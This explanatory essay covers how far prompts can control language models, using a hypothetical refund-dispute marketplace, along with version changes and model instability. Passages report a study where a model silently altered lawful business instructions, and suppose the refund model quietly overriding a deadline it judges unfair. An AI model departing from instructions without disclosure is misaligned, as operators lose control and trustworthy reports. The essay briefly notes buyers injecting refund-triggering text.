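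If no suitable prompt exists, further drafting is wasted effort. If one exists but is hard to find, a longer search might be worthwhile. If a prompt fails on new disputes, the team needs more test cases rather than more drafts. Researchers have studied each possibility, mostly with small or idealised models.

### When no suitable prompt exists

Leading language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For every token, each layer gives the available tokens shares of attention that add up to 100%, and tokens with larger shares contribute more to the result.

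Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, examined what a prefix can do to those shares. A prefix is a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, inserted ahead of the text at every layer. Every ordinary prompt corresponds to some prefix, but most prefixes correspond to no text at all. Anything a prefix can't do is therefore also impossible for a prompt that comes before the case. If A_ij is the share that token *i* normally gives token *j*, and a one-vector prefix takes a share A′_i0, the new share is

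A′_ij = A_ij × (1 − A′_i0)

Suppose that in the jacket dispute the word "arrived" gives 40% of its attention to "black" and 20% to "navy". A prefix that takes half the attention cuts these shares to 20% and 10%, but "black" still gets twice as much as "navy". Fine-tuning can change that ratio because it changes the weights that determine the shares. The prefix can only scale down the layer's original result, t_i, and add a push in a direction *v* that doesn't depend on the case:

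t′_i = (1 − A′_i0) t_i + A′_i0 v

The limit holds exactly only within one layer. The push changes the next layer's input, so attention there can shift, though in fewer ways than fine-tuning allows.

Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to sort digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0% on the same task. Prefixes did much better at bringing out skills that a model already had. When a model had learned four tasks, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model, a prefix combined two familiar tasks, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% when the task was to count how often each digit appeared, which needed a new skill.

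*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of this account. It reports that prefixes substantially changed attention patterns in real language models, especially when they were long, but still performed badly. The disagreement may be partly about what to measure, since a prefix can rescale one layer's attention without changing any of its ratios and still shift attention in the next layer.

The sorting experiment shows that a suitable prompt may not exist, but only when the model lacks the skill for the task. Leading models can compare a black jacket with a listing for a navy one, so a missing skill is unlikely to explain the late refunds. The proof also covers only text placed before the case. It is not known whether text placed after the case can do more, so the marketplace could try its rule in both positions.

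### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They treat a trained model as a predictor that has seen many tasks and uses the prompt as evidence about which one it faces. If τ is a task, the model's prediction is a weighted average:

P(next | prompt) = Σ_τ P(next | prompt, τ) × P(τ | prompt)

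A prompt changes how much weight the model gives each task. In theory, it can match the target perfectly if the target is a single task that training covered and the prompt is long enough to rule out the alternatives.

The researchers tested this with small networks trained on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own random bias. After *k* heads in *n* flips, the ideal predictor for such sequences gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). An operator could prompt this predictor with some flips to make it imitate a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. One head in six flips gives 25% and no heads gives 12.5%, so no six-flip prompt gives 20%. A longer prompt with 40 heads in 200 flips comes close, at 20.3%.

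The researchers then changed the target to a mixture in which half the sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The best predictor starts by giving the two coins equal probability, and after a few flips it gives most of the probability to one of them. No prompt puts the network in that starting state. A run of mostly tails shifts its predictions towards the 20% coin, while an even mix of heads and tails shifts them towards a fair coin, which isn't one of the options. Trained vectors also failed, but full fine-tuning succeeded, as did LoRA on the transformer.

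Following a refund policy with separate rules for clothes and electronics is probably one familiar task for a language model, even if it looks like the two-coin problem, because the model has read many documents that apply different rules to different facts. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what would count as new to a leading model.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves limits for prompts made of ordinary text. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of manageable length. A prompt that is far longer than the answer can also cause the model to give the same answer to different questions, if they have the same length and end in the same token. The first theorem concerns answers of unlimited length and the second requires answers longer than the questions, so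 neither applies to the refund model, which gives one-word answers to disputes that run to hundreds of words.

A counting argument applies more directly. The 136-word refund rule takes up about 180 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^900 prompts of that length, but there are 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, ways to grant or deny 10,000 disputes. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, most of those patterns can't be produced by any prompt that short. The marketplace therefore can't use such a prompt to make its model reproduce an arbitrary list of decisions, but it only needs decisions that follow a rule, and the rule is much shorter than the list.

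### Why universal prompting offers little comfort

Other theorems suggest that input alone can, in principle, control a great deal. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) summarises a proof that a transformer with frozen weights and the right prefix can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that one fixed transformer can compute anything a computer can, if the prompt contains a suitable program and the model can take in enough text. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) concludes that an untuned model with unbounded resources could reproduce a fine-tuned model's behaviour through its input alone.

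These results are compatible with the limits above because in most of them the mathematician chooses the transformer. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), for instance, constructs one so that prompts can program it to approximate continuous functions. The marketplace has to use weights that a provider trained for other purposes.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, avoid that objection by using random, untrained weights. Their prompt makes a single attention layer behave like a standard statistical method that averages known answers:

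f(x) ≈ Σ_i K(x, x_i) y_i / Σ_i K(x, x_i)

Here *x* is the new case, x_i is a stored example with answer y_i, and *K* measures how similar the two cases are. The prompt therefore contains the equivalent of a set of solved cases, and that set may need to be very large. If the cases vary in ten independent ways, halving the error takes roughly 64 times as many examples, even for a fairly smooth function. The prompt also consists of precisely chosen vectors, which an operator can't type into a text service.

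Real services also limit how much text a model can take in and how precisely it calculates. *Position* (2026), a paper on what transformers can compute, warns against taking results that rely on scaling up the transformer and applying them to a fixed model in actual use. To be sure of controlling its model, the marketplace would need a theorem that holds for ordinary text, ordinary trained weights and a limited prompt. None of these results meets all three conditions.

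### When a prompt exists but is hard to find

Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a prompt of manageable length can reach a given score is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. You can easily check a proposed prompt by running it, but no known method can quickly find a suitable prompt in every case. The proof shows how to turn 3-SAT, a notoriously hard logic puzzle, into a search for a prompt, so a fast method for finding prompts would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

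This is a worst-case result, and people write useful prompts every day. It means an automatic search isn't guaranteed to find the best prompt, and a failed search doesn't prove that no good prompt exists.

Experiments suggest that some prompt will often produce the wanted output in a single case. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) call an output reachable from a given text if some prompt makes the model produce it, a concept borrowed from control theory. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens to put in front of them. With three open models from the Falcon and Llama families, they could make the model produce the passage's real next token at least 97% of the time. When the target was instead one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens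 or fewer made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

These models are old, but the results are still a reason not to conclude that an output is impossible because a model rarely produces it. They don't show that one prompt can control many cases, since the search could find a different prompt for every passage. The marketplace could surely get a refusal in any one late dispute by writing "Answer 'deny'", but it would have to know the right answer before asking.

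### When a prompt works only on some cases

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *GenCtrl*, an Apple project. They call a model controllable over a set of outcomes only if it can reach all of them from every starting text. In practice, they require this for nearly every starting text rather than all, and estimate the set by sampling.

In one experiment, three small open models were asked to write stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and received feedback over five turns. Each conversation began with a different, unrelated opening. None of the models was fully controllable without examples. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. Even when the feedback included the requested score and the last story's score, the models often overshot the target.

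Larger Qwen models did better, but without examples or feedback, even the largest, with 14 billion weights, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. These figures may be a poor guide to leading models, and choosing between three labels is easier than hitting a point on a scale. But the marketplace's goal is stricter in one respect, because it needs one rule for every dispute, while Cheng and colleagues allow different instructions for different openings.

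Their sampling method can still help. To have a confidence of 1 − δ of seeing every one of *N* outcomes that occurs with a probability of at least *p*, an operator needs about

m = ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For three labels, 95% confidence and a *p* of 5%, that is 80. If the model never answers "deny" to a late complaint under 80 randomly chosen wordings, "deny" is probably rare across the kinds of wording the staff would write. An unusual wording might still produce it.

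A prompt that works on the test disputes may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues give a limit on the gap between a prompt's score on *N* test cases and its score on all similar cases. With a confidence of 1 − δ,

gap ≤ [√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))] / √N

where *L* is the maximum length of the prompt in tokens and *T* is the size of the vocabulary. For a 180-token rule, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 1.7 million disputes.

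That number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, including gibberish that a program picked for happening to fit the test cases. If staff write one rule before looking at the disputes, a standard statistical bound gives the same assurance with fewer than 200. This difference is another reason to test the winner of a prompt search on fresh disputes. Yu and colleagues also show that, with a specially built model, a prompt that is long relative to the number of test cases can score well on those cases and fail almost everywhere else.

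### Rules above the operator's

Some limits on a prompt are deliberate. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Rules at the top, such as safety constraints, "cannot be overridden by developers or users". Operators can specialise the model within those rules, and their instructions rank above users' instructions.

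Providers train models to give instructions from some sources priority over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers ranked the system message above the user's messages, and those above text found in images or returned by tools. Training models on this ranking made them much more robust than describing it in the system message did, although combining the two sometimes worked best.

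An ordinary refund dispute will rarely conflict with a provider's safety rules, but the model might refuse one about a hunting knife or a prescription drug, even though the marketplace only wants to know whether the item matched its listing. Rephrasing might clear up a misunderstanding about the request, but if the request does break a provider's rule, the marketplace shouldn't count on any wording to get round it.

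### Habits and silent changes

Training can also leave habits that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for that personality favoured answers that mentioned the creatures.

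The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, probably in part because OpenAI used some of the model's own outputs in later training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the goblins.

The episode shows that an operator can inherit a habit from training meant for a different product. An instruction may hide the habit, but the operator has to notice it first and keep the instruction in place. OpenAI doesn't report how well the instruction in this case worked, so the episode doesn't prove that a trained habit can override a prompt.

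*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gives more direct evidence of an instruction failing. The wording of a tool's description affected what models reported about themselves. When the models were told to report only on task outcomes and treat the description's language about strain as cosmetic, the effect persisted in two of the four. Claude Opus 4.5 did not use the tool at all when given this instruction, although it had used it 32 times without the instruction. That removed the effect, but it would be a problem for an operator who needed the model to use the tool.

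An operator can respond more easily when a model objects openly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with an instruction to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 17 tasks while objecting to the instruction and refused 8. GPT-5 objected but complied in 5 tasks and refused 16. The other four models almost never objected or refused.

Silent changes to instructions are harder to catch. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy. Models could suggest changes if they kept them clearly separate from the draft. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without saying so in 62 of the 145 cases (42.8%), making it one of two clear outliers.

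The 2,175 evaluations amount to one attempt per model and instruction, so the study can't tell a consistent tendency from run-to-run variation on a given instruction. With sampling error alone, the rate for similar instructions could be anywhere from about 35% to 51%. Drafting a contract also gives a model more opportunity to make unannounced changes than choosing a label does, so the marketplace shouldn't expect its model to override 43% of refund decisions. But the result concerns a current leading model and the kind of instruction that businesses give every day.

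At the refund desk, the model might silently override the deadline by refunding the buyer whose camera arrived broken and who complained on day 16. It may have understood the deadline but decided that enforcing it was unfair. This is harder to spot because the marketplace's output schema has no field for an objection. A field for the clause that decided the case, and another for any reason to depart from it, would let the model disclose a disagreement. The model could still leave the second field blank or give a reason unrelated to its decision, so staff should also compare decisions with the rule in cases where the rule is clear.

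### Whether fine-tuning would restore control

Fine-tuning can do some things that prompting can't. With fine-tuning, Petrov and colleagues' small model learned to sort in the opposite order, and Genewein and colleagues' networks learned to predict the two-coin mixture. Fine-tuning can also achieve more with the same number of adjustable values. On the digit-counting task, LoRA reached 92% accuracy in one small model, while a prefix scored 0%. Training also makes the search easier because it can adjust weights in small steps, while a prompt search has to jump from word to word.

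These gains come with side effects. When the model learned to sort in descending order, its accuracy at sorting in ascending order fell from 91% to 0%. Losing an unrelated skill such as writing poetry might not matter to the marketplace, but it would matter if the refund model stopped answering "refer". Tuning can also teach a model patterns that nobody intended. If staff granted most jewellery claims because of phone calls that weren't recorded in the files, the model might learn to favour jewellery. The goblin example shows that even a provider with full control of training can miss such a pattern.

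Tuned models also need upkeep. If the marketplace extended its deadline from 14 days to 30, it could edit a prompt in a minute, but a tuned model might need new examples and another round of training and testing. It would need the same work whenever the provider retired the base model. Its answers could also still depend on wording, as they did in Sadrieh's tuned models.

The comparisons between prefixes and weight changes come from small models on artificial tasks, so they show what fine-tuning can do but not how much a refund desk would gain from it. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that models sometimes generalise worse from what they learn through weight changes than from what they read in a prompt. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to help with standards that are hard to describe, such as how worn a "nearly new" coat can be, than with enforcing a deadline.

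Providers argue that stronger models make tuning unnecessary for most customers, and the theory partly supports them. The more tasks training covers, the more often a prompt only has to select one the model already knows. Cheng and colleagues' finding that larger models were more controllable also supports their argument. But AlShikh's result suggests that even a very capable model can depart from a clear instruction.

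There is also a good case for keeping some behaviour out of operators' reach. The marketplace's prompt includes messages from buyers and sellers. If words alone could make the model do anything, a buyer could try to write a message that triggers a refund. The ranking that limits the marketplace's control also helps protect it from such buyers. Petrov and colleagues make the related point that a prompt's limited power helps preserve a model's desirable properties. They add that successful prompt attacks suggest safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them.

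This argument justifies only the limits that a provider has chosen and published. An operator can therefore object to frequent mentions of goblins, or to an unannounced change to lawful payment terms, without asking for a less safe model.

### Testing the late refunds

To find out what is wrong with its late refunds, the marketplace could have staff collect 40 late complaints that the model granted and start by adding a blunt instruction to each file: "This complaint is late. Answer 'deny'." If the model then refuses the refund, a prompt can work for that dispute, although this one is useless as a general rule. If the model still grants the refund under 80 different wordings, staff have good reason to stop looking, although they haven't proved that no prompt would work.

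Suppose the blunt sentence works in all 40 disputes. The marketplace still needs a single rule that works without staff supplying the answer. It tries several versions of the sentence about priority, and one produces 40 refusals. But under the same rule, the model grants refunds on 21 of 300 new late complaints (7%), so the prompt doesn't hold across cases. If 18 of the 21 involve goods that arrived broken, the model may be giving more weight to fairness than to the deadline, and the team could try one more version that explains why the deadline applies even to broken goods.

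But the marketplace can enforce the complaint deadline without relying on wording. Its software already counts the days and passes the result to the model. The software can also refuse late complaints itself, so that the model never sees them. Deciding whether a difference would have mattered to a reasonable buyer still requires judgement, so for that decision the marketplace has to measure how often its prompt fails.

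## Keeping answers stable when the provider changes the model

The marketplace has fitted its refund rule, examples and template to one model, which the provider can replace. Some replacements come with months of notice, but others come with none because the marketplace requested the model by a name that the provider can reassign to a different model.

### Snapshots and names that move

Every request to a provider names a model, either by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is a version that the provider promises not to change before retiring it. An alias points to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest", for example, points to the model that ChatGPT users currently get. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the alias on 5 May 2026 and had moved it to a newer snapshot five times by 24 November. An operator that used it throughout would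 have had six different models in under seven months without editing anything.

Aliases and snapshot names can look alike. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, it is a common misconception that dateless names like the second one point to the newest version.

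OpenAI strongly recommends in *Prompt engineering* that operators pin working applications to a model snapshot. In a 2023 passage quoted in the forum post *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, the company explained that a new model may do worse on some tasks even though most measurements improve.

### What a snapshot leaves free to change

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but this promise doesn't cover the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples tokens. Updates to that software occasionally cause what Anthropic calls "minor differences in observable behavior".

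The differences aren't always minor. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although nobody had replaced the models. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally made absurd tokens likely, so the answer to an English question could contain a few Thai characters. A third, in a compiler, could make the software skip the most probable token. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that answers only "grant" or "deny" has less text in which to correct one.

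A provider's repairs can change answers too. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The marketplace sends photographs with almost every dispute, so the repair could have changed some of its rulings, presumably for the better.

Safety filters can change which model answers a request. Anthropic runs automatic checks on every request to Claude Fable 5 and passes some to an Opus model. Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026 with a new filter that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that some of this routine work would go to Opus 4.8.

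The programming interface used to reach a model may also affect its answers. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* reports that, at a temperature of zero, some fine-tuned models gave consistently different answers through OpenAI's newer interface than through the older one. The researchers suspect that the two interfaces encode prompts differently, but only OpenAI could confirm that.

The marketplace can watch for such changes by rerunning 200 settled disputes every week. This would catch a large fault but could miss a small one. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests would show up in only one or two of the 200 disputes, and might not change any ruling.

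### How long a snapshot lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. For preview models, it may give as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But it announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead, which seems to conflict with the six-month minimum.

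In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also lists the earliest date each current model could be retired, which for Opus 5.5 is 22 September 2027. An earlier version of the policy, *Model Deprecations*, set the minimum notice at six months. Claude 2 got six months' notice in January 2025, but every retirement Anthropic announced in 2026 came with about two months' notice. Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot from September 2025, stopped working after 14 months, on 30 November 2026. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again, but for now requests to them fail.

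Governments can override all of these periods. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. Access returned on 1 July, after what Fortune (2026) describes as two weeks of work between Anthropic and the government.

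The marketplace therefore can't rely on a hosted model to give the same answer indefinitely. An open-weight model offers more stability, because an operator that has downloaded the weights can keep them as long as it likes and choose when to switch. The operator also has to fix the numerical precision, compiler and batch size, which all contributed to Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug and can change an open model's output in the same way. Freezing the software means giving up improvements, and the operator may have to choose between installing a security update and keeping its answers unchanged.

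Renting a model from a cloud company brings the problem back. DigitalOcean gives customers only 14 days' notice before it removes a model from its service.

### The argument over GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of version changes. It is now dated, but it shows how easily an operator can misread such a change. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

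GPT-4's programming improved between the March and June versions, although many readers concluded that the model had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the scoring had confused capability with behaviour. In the code test, the June model had wrapped its programs in formatting marks that stopped them from running. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and scored the programs again, the June model passed 70% of the problems, against 52% for the March model.

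Critics objected that the prime-number test in the first version of the study used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from that mixed set.

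The two results conflict less than they seem to. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. About four in five composite numbers in their range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March model could recognise those as composite without being good at testing whether a number is prime.

The critics' distinction is sound, but as they pointed out, it doesn't help an operator whose product has just stopped working. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the prime-number test by 24.4 points in March but made almost no difference in June, because the model then answered immediately instead of reasoning step by step.

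The medical-exam results are closer to the marketplace's problem. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and at most 4% from wrong to right. On a survey of opinions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the two snapshots. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, only 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers changed between runs, so chance explains little of the 27%.

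### One line in Claude Code's system prompt

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. The model's weights hadn't changed, and customers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's models were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Users noticed the drop in intelligence, but few changed the setting back, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

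On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

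The third change was a line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. The line instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

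This is a modest loss on one evaluation, and Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The more literal reading of Opus 4.7 can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.6 lost as much. But even after weeks of tests, the company that trained the model failed to foresee the effect of one reasonable-sounding line. The marketplace has no reason to be more confident about a line of its own, such as "Keep the explanation under 50 words".

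A loss of 3 points is also easy to miss. On 200 disputes, it means a net six extra mistakes, which might come from eight rulings that became wrong and two that became right. If the new line had no real effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur 11% of the time. Rerunning the same 200 disputes for weeks wouldn't help much. Anthropic found the problem by testing on different material.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes users who objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling them. One warned that in automated work nobody notices a drop in quality until several tasks later. Anthropic now tests every change to the system prompt on each model separately. It has also added waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

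### Moving the refund desk to a new model

Suppose the marketplace's provider announces that it will retire the model. The marketplace first freezes its reference set of 1,000 past disputes, with the rulings that staff have agreed on. It stores them with the exact prompt, the model ID, the effort setting and the old model's answers, since nobody will be able to produce those answers once the model is gone. It should keep all of this in its own files, because a provider may also shut down its storage tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both its prompt storage and its evaluation platform.

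Next, the refund desk runs the old and new models side by side on the same disputes, with the same prompt. It keeps the effort setting the same if the new model allows it, and removes any settings the new model rejects. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* says that changing only the model's name can be enough for some GPT-5.4 customers, if their prompts are short and explicit and their work doesn't rely on strict output formats. The refund desk relies on a strict output format, so it needs the full comparison.

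The provider's notes suggest what to look for. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models made assumptions. At the refund desk, the model might therefore mark more disputes "refer".

The marketplace takes the majority of five runs for each model and finds that the two models agree on 970 of the 1,000 disputes. At 10,000 disputes a month, about 300 would get a different ruling after the model change. Because this estimate comes from only 1,000 disputes, the true number could be from about 200 to 430. Running the old model a second time shows how many of the 30 differences chance alone might produce.

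### Corrections and errors among the changed rulings

Average accuracy doesn't show whether these changes are improvements, so the marketplace's staff need to read all 30. They shouldn't know which model gave which ruling, and they should decide each dispute afresh because the agreed answer may be wrong or may predate a policy change. If two experienced people still disagree about a dispute, it is too close to count for or against either model.

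Suppose the review settles every case and gives these totals:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 905 | 9 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 68 |

The new model corrects 18 rulings and gets 9 wrong that the old one had right. In three more disputes both models are wrong in different ways, for example because the right answer was "refer" and one granted the refund while the other denied it. That makes 30. Accuracy rises from 91.4% to 92.3%, because

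change in accuracy = (corrections − new errors) / disputes = (18 − 9) / 1,000

Every month, about 90 people would get a wrong ruling from the new model where the old one would have been right. A manager who saw only the average would miss this and approve the change. The evidence for the improvement is also weak. If the two models were equally accurate, 27 flips would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 9 about 12% of the time.

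The new errors may also cost more than the corrections save. If most of the corrections concern cheap phone cases and most of the new errors are refusals to refund broken cameras, the old model may have been better for this job. In the other 65 disputes, both models give the same wrong answer. Comparing the two models would not reveal these errors, so the reference set needs answers from people.

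### Rewriting, retesting and releasing

Staff then look for what the new errors have in common. Six of the nine might involve sets, such as six dinner plates of which one arrived in the wrong pattern. The old model treated the set as one item and granted the refund, although the rule never mentioned sets. The new model refused it because the other five plates were fine. The marketplace adds a sentence to the rule: "If the item is a set, judge the set as a whole."

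It then reruns all 1,000 disputes to check that the sentence hasn't made other rulings worse, and tests several hundred new disputes, many involving sets.

Release should start with a period in which both models decide every live dispute but only the old model's ruling counts. Two weeks would cover about 4,600 disputes and, if the models disagree on 3% of them, give staff about 140 disagreements to read. This doubles the number of requests but puts no buyer at risk. The new model can then take over 5% of disputes, later 25%, and finally all of them. At 5% it decides about 500 disputes a month, and perhaps 15 of those rulings will differ from what the old model would have decided. That is enough to reveal failed requests or a large rise in referrals, but not a subtle shift in rulings.

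The marketplace can go back to the old model until that model retires. It should keep the old prompt too, because the rewritten one was fitted to the new model. If it starts work when a 60-day retirement notice arrives, three weeks of testing, two of parallel running and three of gradual release would leave only four days in which it could still go back. It makes more sense to start when a replacement comes out.

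Once the old model is no longer available, the marketplace has to fall back on either its own staff or another provider's model that has passed the same tests. Fable 5's customers needed such a fallback on the day they lost access, when it was too late to start testing one.

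## Deciding whether a system may depend on the answer

After these tests, the marketplace knows a good deal about how its refund model behaves, but it still has to decide whether to let the model settle disputes without anyone checking its answers. Courts, hospitals, laboratories and content platforms face the same decision, often with more at stake, and researchers have tested models on questions from each.

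### Judges who ask a chatbot

*United States v. Deleon* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024) concerned a man who pointed a gun at a shop's cashier, took the money and left within about a minute, apparently without touching anyone. Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" somebody. Judge Kevin Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude what it ordinarily means. He then happened to ask Claude again and got a slightly different answer, which worried him enough to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new conversation every time.

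The 30 answers differed in length and in their examples, but they shared what Newsom calls a common core, the idea that restraint takes bodily contact or some device or barrier. He found the small differences reassuring, since a survey of ordinary people would also produce many phrasings of one idea. The court upheld the longer sentence because earlier decisions bound it, not because of the chatbots' answers.

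Newsom measured how much a definition varied from run to run. He didn't reword the question or ask whether this particular robber had restrained the cashier. A model can define a phrase the same way 30 times and still give different answers on a borderline case. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman use his opinions to argue that the design of the chat window affects how judges treat the answers they read there. A window that shows one answer at a time does make variation easy to miss, and Newsom noticed it only because he asked twice.

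Models' answers vary much more when the question is who should win a case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model summarise each case in five paragraphs, then asked each of three other models 20 times which side should prevail, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question was included in these figures if even one of the 20 answers differed, so any two runs disagreed less often than that. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weight given to the same arguments.

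The legal scholar Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT in 2,000 phrasings each and got conflicting answers, as Kieffaber (2025) recounts in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*. Choi concluded that off-the-shelf models are unreliable judges. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) used his numbers to calculate how often the verdict itself changed. For GPT-4.1, the share of rephrasings that reversed the verdict was at most 1.8% in one scenario, at most 3.0% in another, 2–9% in a third, 28–52% in a fourth and 31–47% in the fifth.

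Arbel and Hoffman favour using models as evidence in contract cases, so they have a reason to prefer the low figures. The high figures come from questions hard enough to reach an appeal court. The estimates also depend on how the model's confidence is interpreted. In one scenario, the implied share of rephrasings that reverse the verdict is at least 28% under one method and at most 3.5% under another.

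In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 hypothetical insurance claims, using nine forms of the question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim, at least one form produced "covered" and at least one "not covered". However, some of the forms would confuse a person too, such as asking whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, and the models were old ones that answered without reasoning. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine forms for 68 of the 138 claims.

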